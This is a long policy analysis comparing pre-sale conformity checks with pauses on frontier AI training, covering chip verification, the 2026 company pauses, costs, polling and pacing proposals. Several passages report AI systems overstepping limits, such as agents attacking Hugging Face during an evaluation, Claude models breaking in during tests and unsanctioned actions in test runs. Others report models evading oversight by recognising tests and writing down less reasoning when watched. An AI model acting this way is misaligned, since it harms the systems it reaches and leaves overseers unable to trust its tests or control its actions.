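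However, the AI Office can enter only premises in the EU, and the largest developers train their models elsewhere. It may also react slowly. A national authority that suspects the American company's chatbot of breaking the law has to ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Companies that build on a model can complain directly if its provider breaks the rules. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes how. The maker of the hiring tool would probably notice a missing document or an unexplained change sooner than an official in Brussels.

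The American company can easily switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but the chatbot, the hiring tool and the medical program would all lose access to it. A hospital that relied on the medical program would need a replacement, so even an easy recall can do harm if nobody has planned for it.

None of these powers can retrieve weights that a developer has published. The Commission can ask the developer to take the files down, and hosts such as Hugging Face can delete theirs, but downloaded copies stay in circulation. Access controls can also fail. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on a public forum. Anyone with a copy can also remove the safety training, at the same cost as Qi and colleagues or less, and the developer cannot update that copy. Checks on openly released models can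 therefore prevent harm only if they happen before publication.

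## How a pause would work

A pause would stop training itself, so it would act earlier than a check at the point of sale. The 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause. Later proposals call for much longer ones, and some describe in detail how governments could enforce them. Each proposal must specify what triggers the pause, which activity stops, who must comply, how others can verify compliance, and what ends the pause.

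### Four proposals

The shortest proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025. Its signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. They want the ban to last until there is both broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". The statement does not specify who would enforce the ban or how anyone would detect a breach.

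Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligent AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced their bill on 3 September 2026. According to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, it would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. MeriTalk reports that the regulator would be a new cabinet-level agency.

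The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants AI development halted, published a draft treaty in 2025 titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It would also limit post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, to 10²³ operations. An international authority would monitor smaller runs above a third threshold.

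The fourth proposal comes from an October 2026 working paper by researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other universities. They call it a "hardwired pause" because it relies on chips that can run AI models but are of no practical use for training them.

| Proposal | Trigger | What stops | Who must comply | Verification | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | None stated | Development of superintelligence | Everyone, by implication | None stated | Scientific consensus and public support |
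| Sanders–Casar bill | Becoming law | Superintelligence; for a time, all advanced AI development | Developers under US law | A federal agency | Working regulator and rules; the superintelligence ban is permanent |
| Draft treaty | Entry into force | Training above set thresholds, and some research | The US, China and other parties | Chip tracking, an international authority, and states' own intelligence | When development can proceed without the risks |
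| Hardwired pause | A US–China agreement | Frontier training and production of chips usable for it | The US, China and preferably others | Chip census, factory controls, checks on chip use | About ten years |

Unlike these pauses, *Coordinated Pausing*, an older scheme from the Centre for the Governance of AI, takes effect only when a model fails evaluations for dangerous capabilities. Its developer then stops certain research and notifies other developers, who stop related work too. They resume once adequate precautions are in place. This would keep most of the industry running most of the time, but it depends on the same tests that models have begun to detect. A pause that starts with a law or treaty avoids that problem, but its supporters have to persuade politicians before there is a failed test to cite as evidence.

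It is hard to define what a pause should stop. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence partly as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks", but they don't specify which humans or how broad a range. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. A court could plausibly decide that the permanent ban covered a product already on sale. The treaty's thresholds are much clearer, since an inspector can estimate computing operations from the number of chips and the running time. But they measure danger only indirectly, and a developer who finds a more efficient method can build a stronger model under the same limit.

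Stopping training also does not restrict models that already exist. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes between the capacities to restrict training, post-training and inference (running a finished model). If developers have already trained a dangerous system, restrictions on inference matter most.

### Chips that can run a model but not train one

When a chatbot answers a question, the chips pass the text through the model, and the model's parameters stay the same. Training needs more. The chips must also work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter contributed to an error, then adjust the parameters, and thousands of chips have to keep exchanging the results. An inference-only chip restricts the operations that only training requires. Two authors of the working paper, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley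 Holliday, explain the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Put in order, the steps are roughly these:

1. The United States and China agree to pause, each on condition that it can verify the other's compliance.
2. Factories stop making chips that can train frontier models.
3. Governments find and register the existing ones, using manufacturing, sales and tax records.
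4. Inspectors check that the registered chips do only permitted work, mainly inference.
5. Factories switch to inference-only chips, which could be built to accept only models that have passed safety standards.
6. As the new chips arrive, owners retire the old ones.

In an opinion article in Mint, three of the researchers add that some chips could have a single approved model's parameters built into the circuits. Such chips exist, but few customers want them because new models replace old ones every few months. A pause would remove that drawback. The three would also allow "scientific preserves" under international supervision, where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared projects.

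The second step is the easiest to enforce because so few companies can make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes the bottlenecks. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the fast memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the smallest circuits. The German company Zeiss is the only supplier of the mirrors in those machines. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody today could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips.

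Phone chips and AI chips come from some of the same factories, but *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a web page by the pause advocates at If Anyone Builds It, argues that they differ enough for inspectors to tell them apart. Telling a training chip from an inference chip is harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists several chips specialised for inference, including Amazon's Inferentia, and warns that people could repurpose some of them for training without much effort. Designers would have to make future inference chips that are deliberately bad at training and that can withstand determined attempts to get round the restriction. *Mechanisms to Verify* rates this as moderately feasible and estimates that it would take one to four years.

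During those years the pause would depend on the third and fourth steps, which concern chips already in use. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), new chips are much easier to track than those already sold. Fithian answers that AI chips are expensive and leave a long paper trail, since a business that hid a $10 million purchase from the tax authorities would lose large deductions. This argument should hold for companies, but it is less convincing for a government that buys chips for a secret programme and pays no tax on them.

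Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, reports the working paper's estimate that governments could locate more than 99.9% of existing chips. He is one of the working paper's 26 authors and runs a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Even if the estimate is right, up to 10,000 of every ten million chips could be missed. That would matter if the missing chips were enough for a forbidden training run.

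### Could it last ten years?

The three researchers in Mint think a hardwired pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Combining their figures with two outside estimates gives a rough test of this claim.

Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of research on verification, puts the limit of enforcement at around 10,000 H100-equivalents (researchers use the H100, an Nvidia chip, as a unit). A pause looks enforceable as long as a forbidden run needs more than that. How long this lasts depends on how quickly better algorithms reduce the chips needed for a run like Astra's by a factor of ten.

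Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate the requirement falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, and by a factor of ten in just over two years. An evader who wanted to overtake Astra would need a larger run. The second column of results assumes one ten times as large:

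| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Years until an Astra-sized run needs 10,000 chips | Years until a run ten times larger does |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 2.8 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| By a factor of 2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| By a factor of 1.5 | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| By a factor of 1.26 | 10 | 20 |

The table treats Astra's chips as H100s, although they are more powerful. If each is worth three H100s, the first row gains about a year. An evader with 10,000 chips could also run a job for longer. A job that takes five months on 100,000 chips would take a little over four years on 10,000, even if algorithms did not improve. In the other direction, the enforcement limit may be too optimistic. According to the summary, active concealment could raise it, and a passage quoted in the discussion of *Is a pause enforceable?* states that inspectors could not rule out hidden facilities with full confidence even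 at 100,000 H100-equivalents.

A decade is therefore possible, but only if progress in algorithms slows a lot. It might slow because researchers need chips to test new methods, and a pause would take most of those chips away. The treaty would also forbid some of the research. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a state could develop better methods on a small secret cluster and use them later in a larger run. Existing models may be able to help with that research, and running them takes relatively few chips. Inspectors could scan what people ask the models to do, but they would need to cover virtually every cluster to be confident of catching such research.

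The switch to inference-only chips may also come too late. If the chips take four years to arrive and efficiency keeps improving at the old rate, an Astra-sized run will fit on about 1,600 chips before the switch is complete. The evidence supports a pause of several years better than one of ten, and the case for more than ten rests on assumptions nobody has tested.

Some proposals rely less on chips. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. This needs no new technology, and inspectors may learn about a secret method that a chip count would miss. But each government would have to let a rival's officials into its most valuable companies, and the inspectors could not check a laboratory they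 didn't know existed.

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to lengthen the "breakout time", the period Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb after breaking the agreement, so that others could respond. *AI breakout time* applies this idea to AI, where inspectors would need to make cheating slow and visible rather than impossible. The deal with Iran eventually collapsed for political reasons, which *AI breakout time* regards as mostly unrelated to this part of the design. A pause on AI could also collapse for political reasons.

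### What the pauses of 2026 show

While researchers were designing treaties, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work. The details of OpenAI's pauses come mainly from its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and press reports. Those of Anthropic's first pause come mainly from its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for resuming |
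|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release; also its largest planned training run | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Stronger security and more tests, as judged by OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September | An agent that reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, or earlier probing of government websites; reports differ | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | At most about ten weeks for the next model it released | OpenAI's confidence that it had additional safeguards |
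| Anthropic, summer | Break-ins by Claude models during tests | Higher-risk training environments, in which models practise tasks; also outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks | Anthropic's own judgement |
| Anthropic, November | A decision to improve security and alignment first | The start of pretraining, the first and longest stage, for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better security and alignment, as judged by Anthropic |

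OpenAI's September pause was the broadest, and its end date is the least clear. In *AI #197*, Zvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model in early December, so OpenAI had resumed at least that work by then. On 30 November, Amodei announced the delay of pretraining in a post that Common Dreams reproduces.

These episodes weaken the claim that pausing is illusory. Developers with billions of dollars at stake stopped valuable training at short notice, including some already in progress, and stayed in business. They also managed to define what they were stopping. But three of the four pauses followed an accident, and waiting for an accident works only if the first one is survivable.

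The companies also decided for themselves when to resume. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had promised that if a model reached the "critical" level in its safety policy, it would pause development until it could build better controls. On 1 September it placed Astra at that level for cybersecurity, and two days later it began the release, with the model's strongest hacking abilities restricted. OpenAI could fairly say that it had spent August building those controls. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that outside testers could not tell whether Astra was safe, because it recognised tests about half the time and wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. A regulator with power over the conditions for resuming might have accepted OpenAI's controls or held the model back.

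These pauses also do not show that rivals would stop. Rodriguez points out that every week a company waits, its competitors can win customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's policy has allowed it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protection. One company can bear a pause of a few weeks, but that is not evidence that it would wait ten years, or that outsiders could verify that it had. In September, outsiders had little beyond OpenAI's word, because the company did not announce its embedded evaluators until November.

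In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company could comply only by switching them off for everyone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. So a government can stop a company quickly when the product runs on that company's computers. But Anthropic noted that others could already reproduce the flaw in question on rival systems. The order concerned the use of finished models, and no government has yet had to verify a stop to training.

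### Rivals and China

The most common argument against a pause is still that somebody else would carry on. Amodei makes it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In February he said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made a similar offer in January, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Amodei's statements are compatible if he thinks other countries will never slow down, but then his offer means little.

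The hardwired pause was designed to meet this objection. It begins only when both powers agree, and neither has to trust the other. Fithian adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. According to PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, could make 7-nanometre AI chips in 2024, but with many defects and about three years behind the leading process. PauseAI campaigns for a pause, and its account is two years old.

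If China refused, the plan's supporters would have much less to propose. Fithian thinks controls on equipment could slow a superpower that openly kept building AI, but that forcing it to pause would be far harder than reaching an agreement. Holliday suggests that the United States could stop alone for a while to interest China in a deal. Whoever is ahead might be able to pause alone briefly without losing much of their lead, since AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, presumably because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models. That effect would weaken the longer the pause lasted, as Chinese researchers learned to make progress on their own.

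The larger obstacle is that neither government wants to stop. Holliday says political will may be the hardest part of the plan. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is pessimistic about both domestic and international rules, though less so about domestic ones, and cautions that political will could change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world. A US–China pause is unlikely at present, as critics say, but they often present this as a technical fact. Much of the technical work suggests that the first few years of a pause would be enforceable if both governments wanted one.

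### Catching up afterwards

A second objection is that even if governments could enforce a pause, AI progress would jump dangerously when it ended. Chips would keep getting cheaper during the pause, and researchers would keep finding better methods. Developers would then use all of these improvements at once, and society would get several years of progress in a few months.

AI Impacts, a research group, looked for such jumps in other technologies and found none. A reader of its blog replied that AI might be an exception, because its progress may depend on computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone is training frontier models. This is a strong objection to a pause that stops only training, as the 2023 letter proposed, because companies could stockpile chips in the meantime. It is a weaker objection to the hardwired pause, in which nobody makes training-capable chips and owners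 retire the old ones, because developers would have to wait for new hardware after the pause. The wait might be short, though, because factories that had been making inference-only chips could probably switch back to making training-capable ones.

Algorithms would keep improving under any of the four proposals, except to the extent that the treaty's research limits worked. A commenter on *Is pausing AI possible?* thinks calling any of this a pause is misleading. The commenter estimates that a strictly enforced limit on computing power would slow AI by a factor of two to four, and that the best policies would delay superhuman AI by no more than a couple of years. The commenter gives no calculation, but the estimate roughly agrees with the first row of the table above. A two-year delay could still be useful if researchers had a plan for that time.

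### Lost benefits, and a pause that never ends

Most of today's uses would continue during a pause on training. Rodriguez stresses that people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini exactly as before, and that businesses and scientists have barely explored what existing models can do. But if a later model would have helped to cure a disease, patients would wait longer for the cure, and nobody can say how many patients or how long. The scientific preserves would recover part of that benefit, as long as supervisors could tell training a medical model from work on a stronger general model.

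Mint acknowledges that the hardwired version could make the developers of approved models privileged monopolists, because no newcomer could train a competitor. Hardwiring would also make dangerous faults harder to fix, a drawback that gets less attention. A provider can retrain an ordinary model when somebody discovers such a fault, but if the parameters are part of the circuit, the owner has to replace the chip or rely on outside filters. Approval would have to hold for the life of the hardware, so it would depend even more on tests that assessors don't yet know how to run.

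Whether a pause would be temporary depends on the condition for ending it. The Statement's ban would last until there is a broad scientific consensus, but scientists have never agreed on how to recognise one, so the ban could last indefinitely, and some signatories would not mind. The Sanders–Casar pause would end once a regulator is working and has its rules and model reviews in place. This condition is clearer, but it gives opponents of AI a reason to delay the regulator and the industry a reason to accept a weak one. A fixed ten-year term would avoid both problems, but it would end even if no one had learned to make the models safe.

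The opposite fear is that a pause would achieve nothing. The Australian Institute of International Affairs argues that knowledge cannot be uninvented once it has spread, and that governments should control the most dangerous uses of AI instead. This is largely right for existing models but less persuasive for the next generation, because a developer who knows how to train a frontier model still needs 100,000 chips to do it.

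### What the public wants

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published in early October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*). Majorities of every party, age group and gender chose "too fast".

None of the answers mentioned a pause. Somebody who thinks AI is developing too fast may want a treaty, stricter product checks or fewer data centres nearby. The Future of Life Institute asked a more specific question in a survey released with its 2025 statement, and 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who might be satisfied by certification that the AI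 is safe and controllable.

Krueger goes further, claiming that Americans across the political spectrum now favour a pause on AI development itself. He reports that most, including 70% of Democrats, would support American companies pausing on their own until Congress acts. He also notes that 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres in the November 2026 elections went against the industry. He concedes that voters had other reasons to oppose data centres, such as higher power bills. The results show that candidates can win votes by opposing the industry, but they are weak evidence of what voters think about training runs.

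Question wording can shift poll results by several percentage points. In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research group, found 51% of Americans in favour of a pause on AI research and 25% against. The polling company YouGov had earlier found 58% to 61% in favour, using questions that Rethink Priorities considered less neutral than its own. Supporters outnumbered opponents in all of these polls, but respondents did not have to weigh a ten-year halt against higher prices, slower medical progress or a Chinese lead. They would hear about these constantly if Congress took up such a law.

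### Pausing and pacing

Amodei wants to slow AI down without stopping it, which he calls pacing the frontier. His November essay sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the whole frontier. Fudan University, which reviewed Anthropic's June proposal to slow or pause development, reports that the company has cited METR's finding on the length of task a frontier model can complete in half of its attempts. That length doubles about every four months. If the trend continued for two years, the length would grow 64-fold. Pacing that doubled the interval to eight months would limit the growth to eight-fold, while a fully effective pause would prevent any growth. On the same trend, Anthropic's six-week delay is about a third of the time one doubling takes.

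Pausing and pacing overlap in practice. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, lists four ways to pace American companies, and the first is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including internal ones. A regulator could enforce it by making companies spend all their computing power on inference. Repeated short pauses would then amount to pacing, unlike a pause without an end date.

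A pause requires only a definition of the forbidden activity, while pacing AI development requires a measure of progress, and nobody has agreed on one. Zvi reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a measure. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word in a text, so lower values are better. It is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, but it does not directly measure whether a model can break into a hospital's computers. A company could also make its models more dangerous by training them to use tools, with little change in the base model's perplexity.

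Critics doubt that pacing would restrain anyone. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, Common Dreams reports. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies AI law, liked much of the essay but said that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported would do little of what it describes. Sanders, also quoted by Common Dreams, objected that a driver heading for a cliff should brake, not merely slow down. His comparison assumes that the danger is visible in advance. Amodei's case for pacing depends on evaluators recognising danger in time to slow down further, but so far the companies have mostly recognised it after an accident.

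## Conformity assessment and a pause compared

Amodei's pacing combines audits and delays, so it belongs to neither side of the dispute that began in 2023. Comparing the two original positions in their pure forms makes pacing easier to judge. In the table, a product check is a binding assessment before sale, and a pause is a halt to training more capable models.

| Criterion | Product check | Pause |
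|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Known harms from a product with a defined use | Harms from models more capable than today's, including harms during training |
| Time needed to start | Two years or more to write standards, plus time to train assessors | Days for one company, probably years for a verified agreement between states |
| Evidence required | Tests, documents and audits for each product | Grounds for thinking the next models may be dangerous, then proof that everyone has stopped |
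| Burden of proof | On the provider before sale, mostly on the authorities afterwards | On whoever wants to resume |
| Cost | Thousands of euros per system, or hundreds of thousands for a company starting from nothing | Idle equipment and late benefits |
| Effect on competition | Fixed costs weigh most on small companies | Protects whoever already has the best models |
| Need for international agreement | None, to control sales in one market | None for a short halt, but essential for a long one |
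| If the policy is mistaken | Dangerous models carry certificates, or safe ones arrive late | The world waits for nothing, or a secret developer takes the lead |

A pause could take effect faster than its critics suppose. The first European AI standard took almost three and a half years to acquire legal effect, and most of the others are still missing. American plans are no further along. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reviews a framework that OpenAI proposed in June. The framework's clause overriding state laws was far more developed than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessor institutions on which the rest depends. A government can order a halt without any of these. According to thezvi in *AI #173*, the US government shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that same month by imposing export controls at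 5:23 on a Friday afternoon. An international pause with verification would take much longer to arrange.

The burden of proof matters most where tests are weak. Under product law, a provider shows conformity once, and an authority that later wants the product off the market has to find a fault. During a pause, nobody has to show that a particular model is dangerous, and uncertainty is a reason not to continue. This is an advantage when tests can miss rare failures or when models recognise that they are being tested. But if resuming required proof that a model will never cause harm, the pause could not end, because no developer can prove that. The condition for resuming therefore has to be something short of proof.

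Either policy can entrench the leaders, but a pause that companies arrange among themselves has an additional legal problem. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* raises the question of whether American antitrust law would treat such a pause as collusion to restrict production. Companies that stop because a law requires it would not face this problem.

Many people decide the matter on the last row of the table. Suppose a one-year pause delays treatments that would have saved a million lives, and a catastrophe would kill a billion people. The pause saves lives in expectation if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can measure either number, but the calculation shows why two people who agree completely about the benefits of AI can still disagree about a pause.

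### What checks cost, and what waiting costs

The best-known estimates of assessment costs come from the drafting of the AI Act. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification might add €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the system's value. These figures exclude the cost of building a quality management system from scratch, which a supporting study led by the Brussels think tank CEPS estimated at €193,000 to €330,000 at the start and €71,400 a year afterwards. A start-up with one customer could therefore spend more on its quality system than it earned from the sale.

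The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally critical of technology regulation, put the cost much higher, at €31 billion over five years, in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021). CEPS objected that the estimate used its figures for companies with no existing safeguards, which made the total a worst case.

These numbers are for ordinary high-risk software. For a frontier developer, a rough comparison is the $100 million a year that a draft American bill would give CAISI. Over three years that comes to $300 million, or 3% of the $10 billion in development spending that makes a company "very large" under the FRONTIER Act, so one such company could fund the whole institute without much difficulty.

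Waiting costs a developer more than paperwork does. If 100,000 chips that rent for an assumed $2.50 an hour each sat idle for six weeks, the loss would be about $250 million. Anthropic's six-week delay probably wasted less than a full stop would have, since UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research runs continued. The competitive loss is harder to estimate. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

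Estimates of what a pause would cost society vary widely. Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that generative AI could raise world output by 7%, or almost $7 trillion, over ten years, assuming wide adoption and that AI could take over up to a quarter of current work. If that gain arrived evenly, a six-month delay would lower output by about $350 billion in each of those years. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu assumed that AI would profitably take over only about 5% of tasks, and estimated that it would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% in ten years. By his estimate, the delay would cost less than a tenth as much relative to the size of the economy.

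Both forecasts mostly concern companies adopting the kind of AI that existed when the economists wrote, which a pause on training would not stop. They therefore overstate the cost of a pause, unless the models it prevented would have been far more useful than those of 2023. Amodei believes they would be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

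The Stanford economist Charles Jones modeled the benefits and dangers of AI together in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He assumed that AI would raise growth to 10% a year and carry a 1% annual risk of human extinction. Under one common assumption about how people value extra income, the model implies that society should continue with AI for about 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income matters less to people who are already rich, society should stop much earlier. The result depends too heavily on that assumption to settle the dispute, but it does show that large economic benefits alone are a weak argument against stopping.

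### Three cases

In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), doctors describe a 60-year-old man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months after asking ChatGPT how to cut chloride from his diet. He became psychotic and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors never saw his conversation, but when they put a similar question to an older version of ChatGPT, it suggested bromide without a specific health warning.

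A pause on training would not have protected him, because the model already existed. It might have prolonged the danger if the next version would have given a better answer. A product check suits this case well, because an assessor can write a few thousand questions about diet and medicines, have doctors mark the answers and set a limit for dangerous ones. But European law would not have required this, since a general chatbot needs no conformity assessment however many people ask it about their health. The remedy is to extend the checks to such chatbots, which does not depend on how fast companies train the next model.

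In the second case, a model helps an attacker find a way into a hospital's network. An assessor can measure how often the model refuses such requests, and a regulator can keep it off the market until the safeguards improve. But it is hard to decide what the model should refuse. thezvi writes that the June shutdown began because Fable 5 would find security flaws in a program when asked to "fix this code", although it refused requests to attack a server. Two other models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, easily found the same flaws. The hospital's own security staff need help finding such flaws, so a stricter pass mark would protect the hospital from some attackers but leave more of its software unrepaired.

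A pause would leave today's hacking tools in use and prevent better ones, for defenders as well as attackers. Neither policy would do much against a determined attacker if only one country adopted it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI on 4 November, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index. A product check is the better choice against casual misuse of these tools, but only an international halt would limit what a well-resourced group can obtain.

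The third case is a model that escapes its developer's control during training. Singh (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Amodei worries a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a forecast by the head of one company, but a smaller version has already happened. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 test runs in late July, according to Freedom Bunker.

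A check before sale comes too late to prevent harm during training or testing. A pause works if it begins before the dangerous run, but most of the pauses in 2026 did not. It also has to cover more than training. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation of existing models, and a ban on new training runs would not have stopped that evaluation. An inspection of the test network, which would have been a conformity assessment of the laboratory rather than the product, might have prevented the attack.

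### When an approval rule becomes a pause

Under approval regulation, nothing goes ahead until an authority accepts the evidence that it is safe. This combines a check that applicants can pass with a halt for everyone who has not yet passed.

In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send its laboratory and animal results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait 30 days, during which the agency can forbid the trial. Trials usually proceed from a few dozen volunteers to several hundred patients and then to a few thousand. The company then applies for approval, and the FDA normally aims to decide within about ten months. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market.

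In 2016 Joseph DiMasi and two other economists estimated that developing an approved drug costs $2.6 billion, including the cost of failed drugs. Nearly half of that was the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited, assuming 10.5% a year. The industry survives because patients and insurers pay for the drugs that are approved.

An earlier American rule was closer to a simple delay. Under the drug law of 1938, a company could start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence for the sedative thalidomide was inadequate, and she kept restarting the 60-day period by asking for more. The manufacturer gave up in 1962. By then the drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries, and that year Congress made approval compulsory. The waiting period alone would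 have delayed the sale by two months. It protected Americans only because Kelsey used the time and had the power to demand better data.

Nuclear licensing applies the same principle to a plant and its site. An applicant has to show what would happen to the plant in an earthquake or if a cooling pipe broke. Engineers can estimate such risks because they understand the parts. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, uses nuclear power as an example of an industry with regular, extensive risk assessments, and warns that AI research could easily take decades to reach a mature understanding of AI's risks. No frontier AI company could currently supply the kind of evidence that nuclear licensing requires.

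In 1976 California barred new nuclear power plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose permanently of high-level waste. Any company could apply to build a plant once that condition was met. Half a century later the country still had no permanent repository for the waste, and the condition had kept new plants out as effectively as a permanent ban would have.

How long an approval rule holds things up depends on the chance of passing. Suppose a review takes three months, and a developer that fails applies again at once with the same independent chance *p*. The average wait is 3/*p* months:

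| Chance of passing each review | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 months |
| 50% | 6 months |
| 10% | 2.5 years |
| 1% | 25 years |
| 0% | No end |

Real attempts are not independent, because developers improve their models or learn what the reviewer likes. The two extreme cases in the table still hold. An assessment that nobody can pass is a pause, whatever it is called. When every developer passes, the assessment adds only a fee and a three-month delay, and developers can avoid the delay by applying early enough. New York's audit law for hiring software belongs with this second case because it has no pass mark.

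The shutdown of Fable 5 was an accidental test of a very strict condition for release. The government said the model could return once Anthropic had fixed the flaw, and thezvi thought that impossible without taking away the model's ability to write secure code. The condition was therefore a pause for as long as officials insisted on it. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, so officials presumably accepted something less. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* compares the episode to a country without drug regulation that bans a drug overnight after a few patients fall ill, without knowing what would satisfy it. With a published standard, Anthropic would at least have known what it had to show.

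Galibert and Ribeiro's choice between standards and a pause is therefore partly a choice of how high to set the pass mark. The remaining disagreement is whether the check should come before sale or before training.

To avoid demanding the impossible, Karnofsky suggests that companies and regulators start with rough commitments and revise them often as failures appear, much as software companies release early and improve. That is sensible for problems like bad medical advice. But for a model that might escape, the first failure could leave no chance to revise the commitments, so they would have to be strict from the start.

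### Amodei's five principles

The second part of Amodei's essay, published on 30 November 2026, turns pacing into an outline for federal legislation. The most detailed summary is in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which is hostile to the plan. Its five principles are:

1. Risk assessments. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it. They would publish serious incidents and show sensitive material to evaluators or regulators.
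2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies or organisations they license would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, and would try to steal the developer's secrets. The government could block a model's release, its internal use or its training.
3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would have to admit them, as large banks admit supervisors.
4. A speed limit on self-improvement. For 60 to 90 days at first, a significantly more capable model could not help to build future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the period substantially, and safety work would be exempt.
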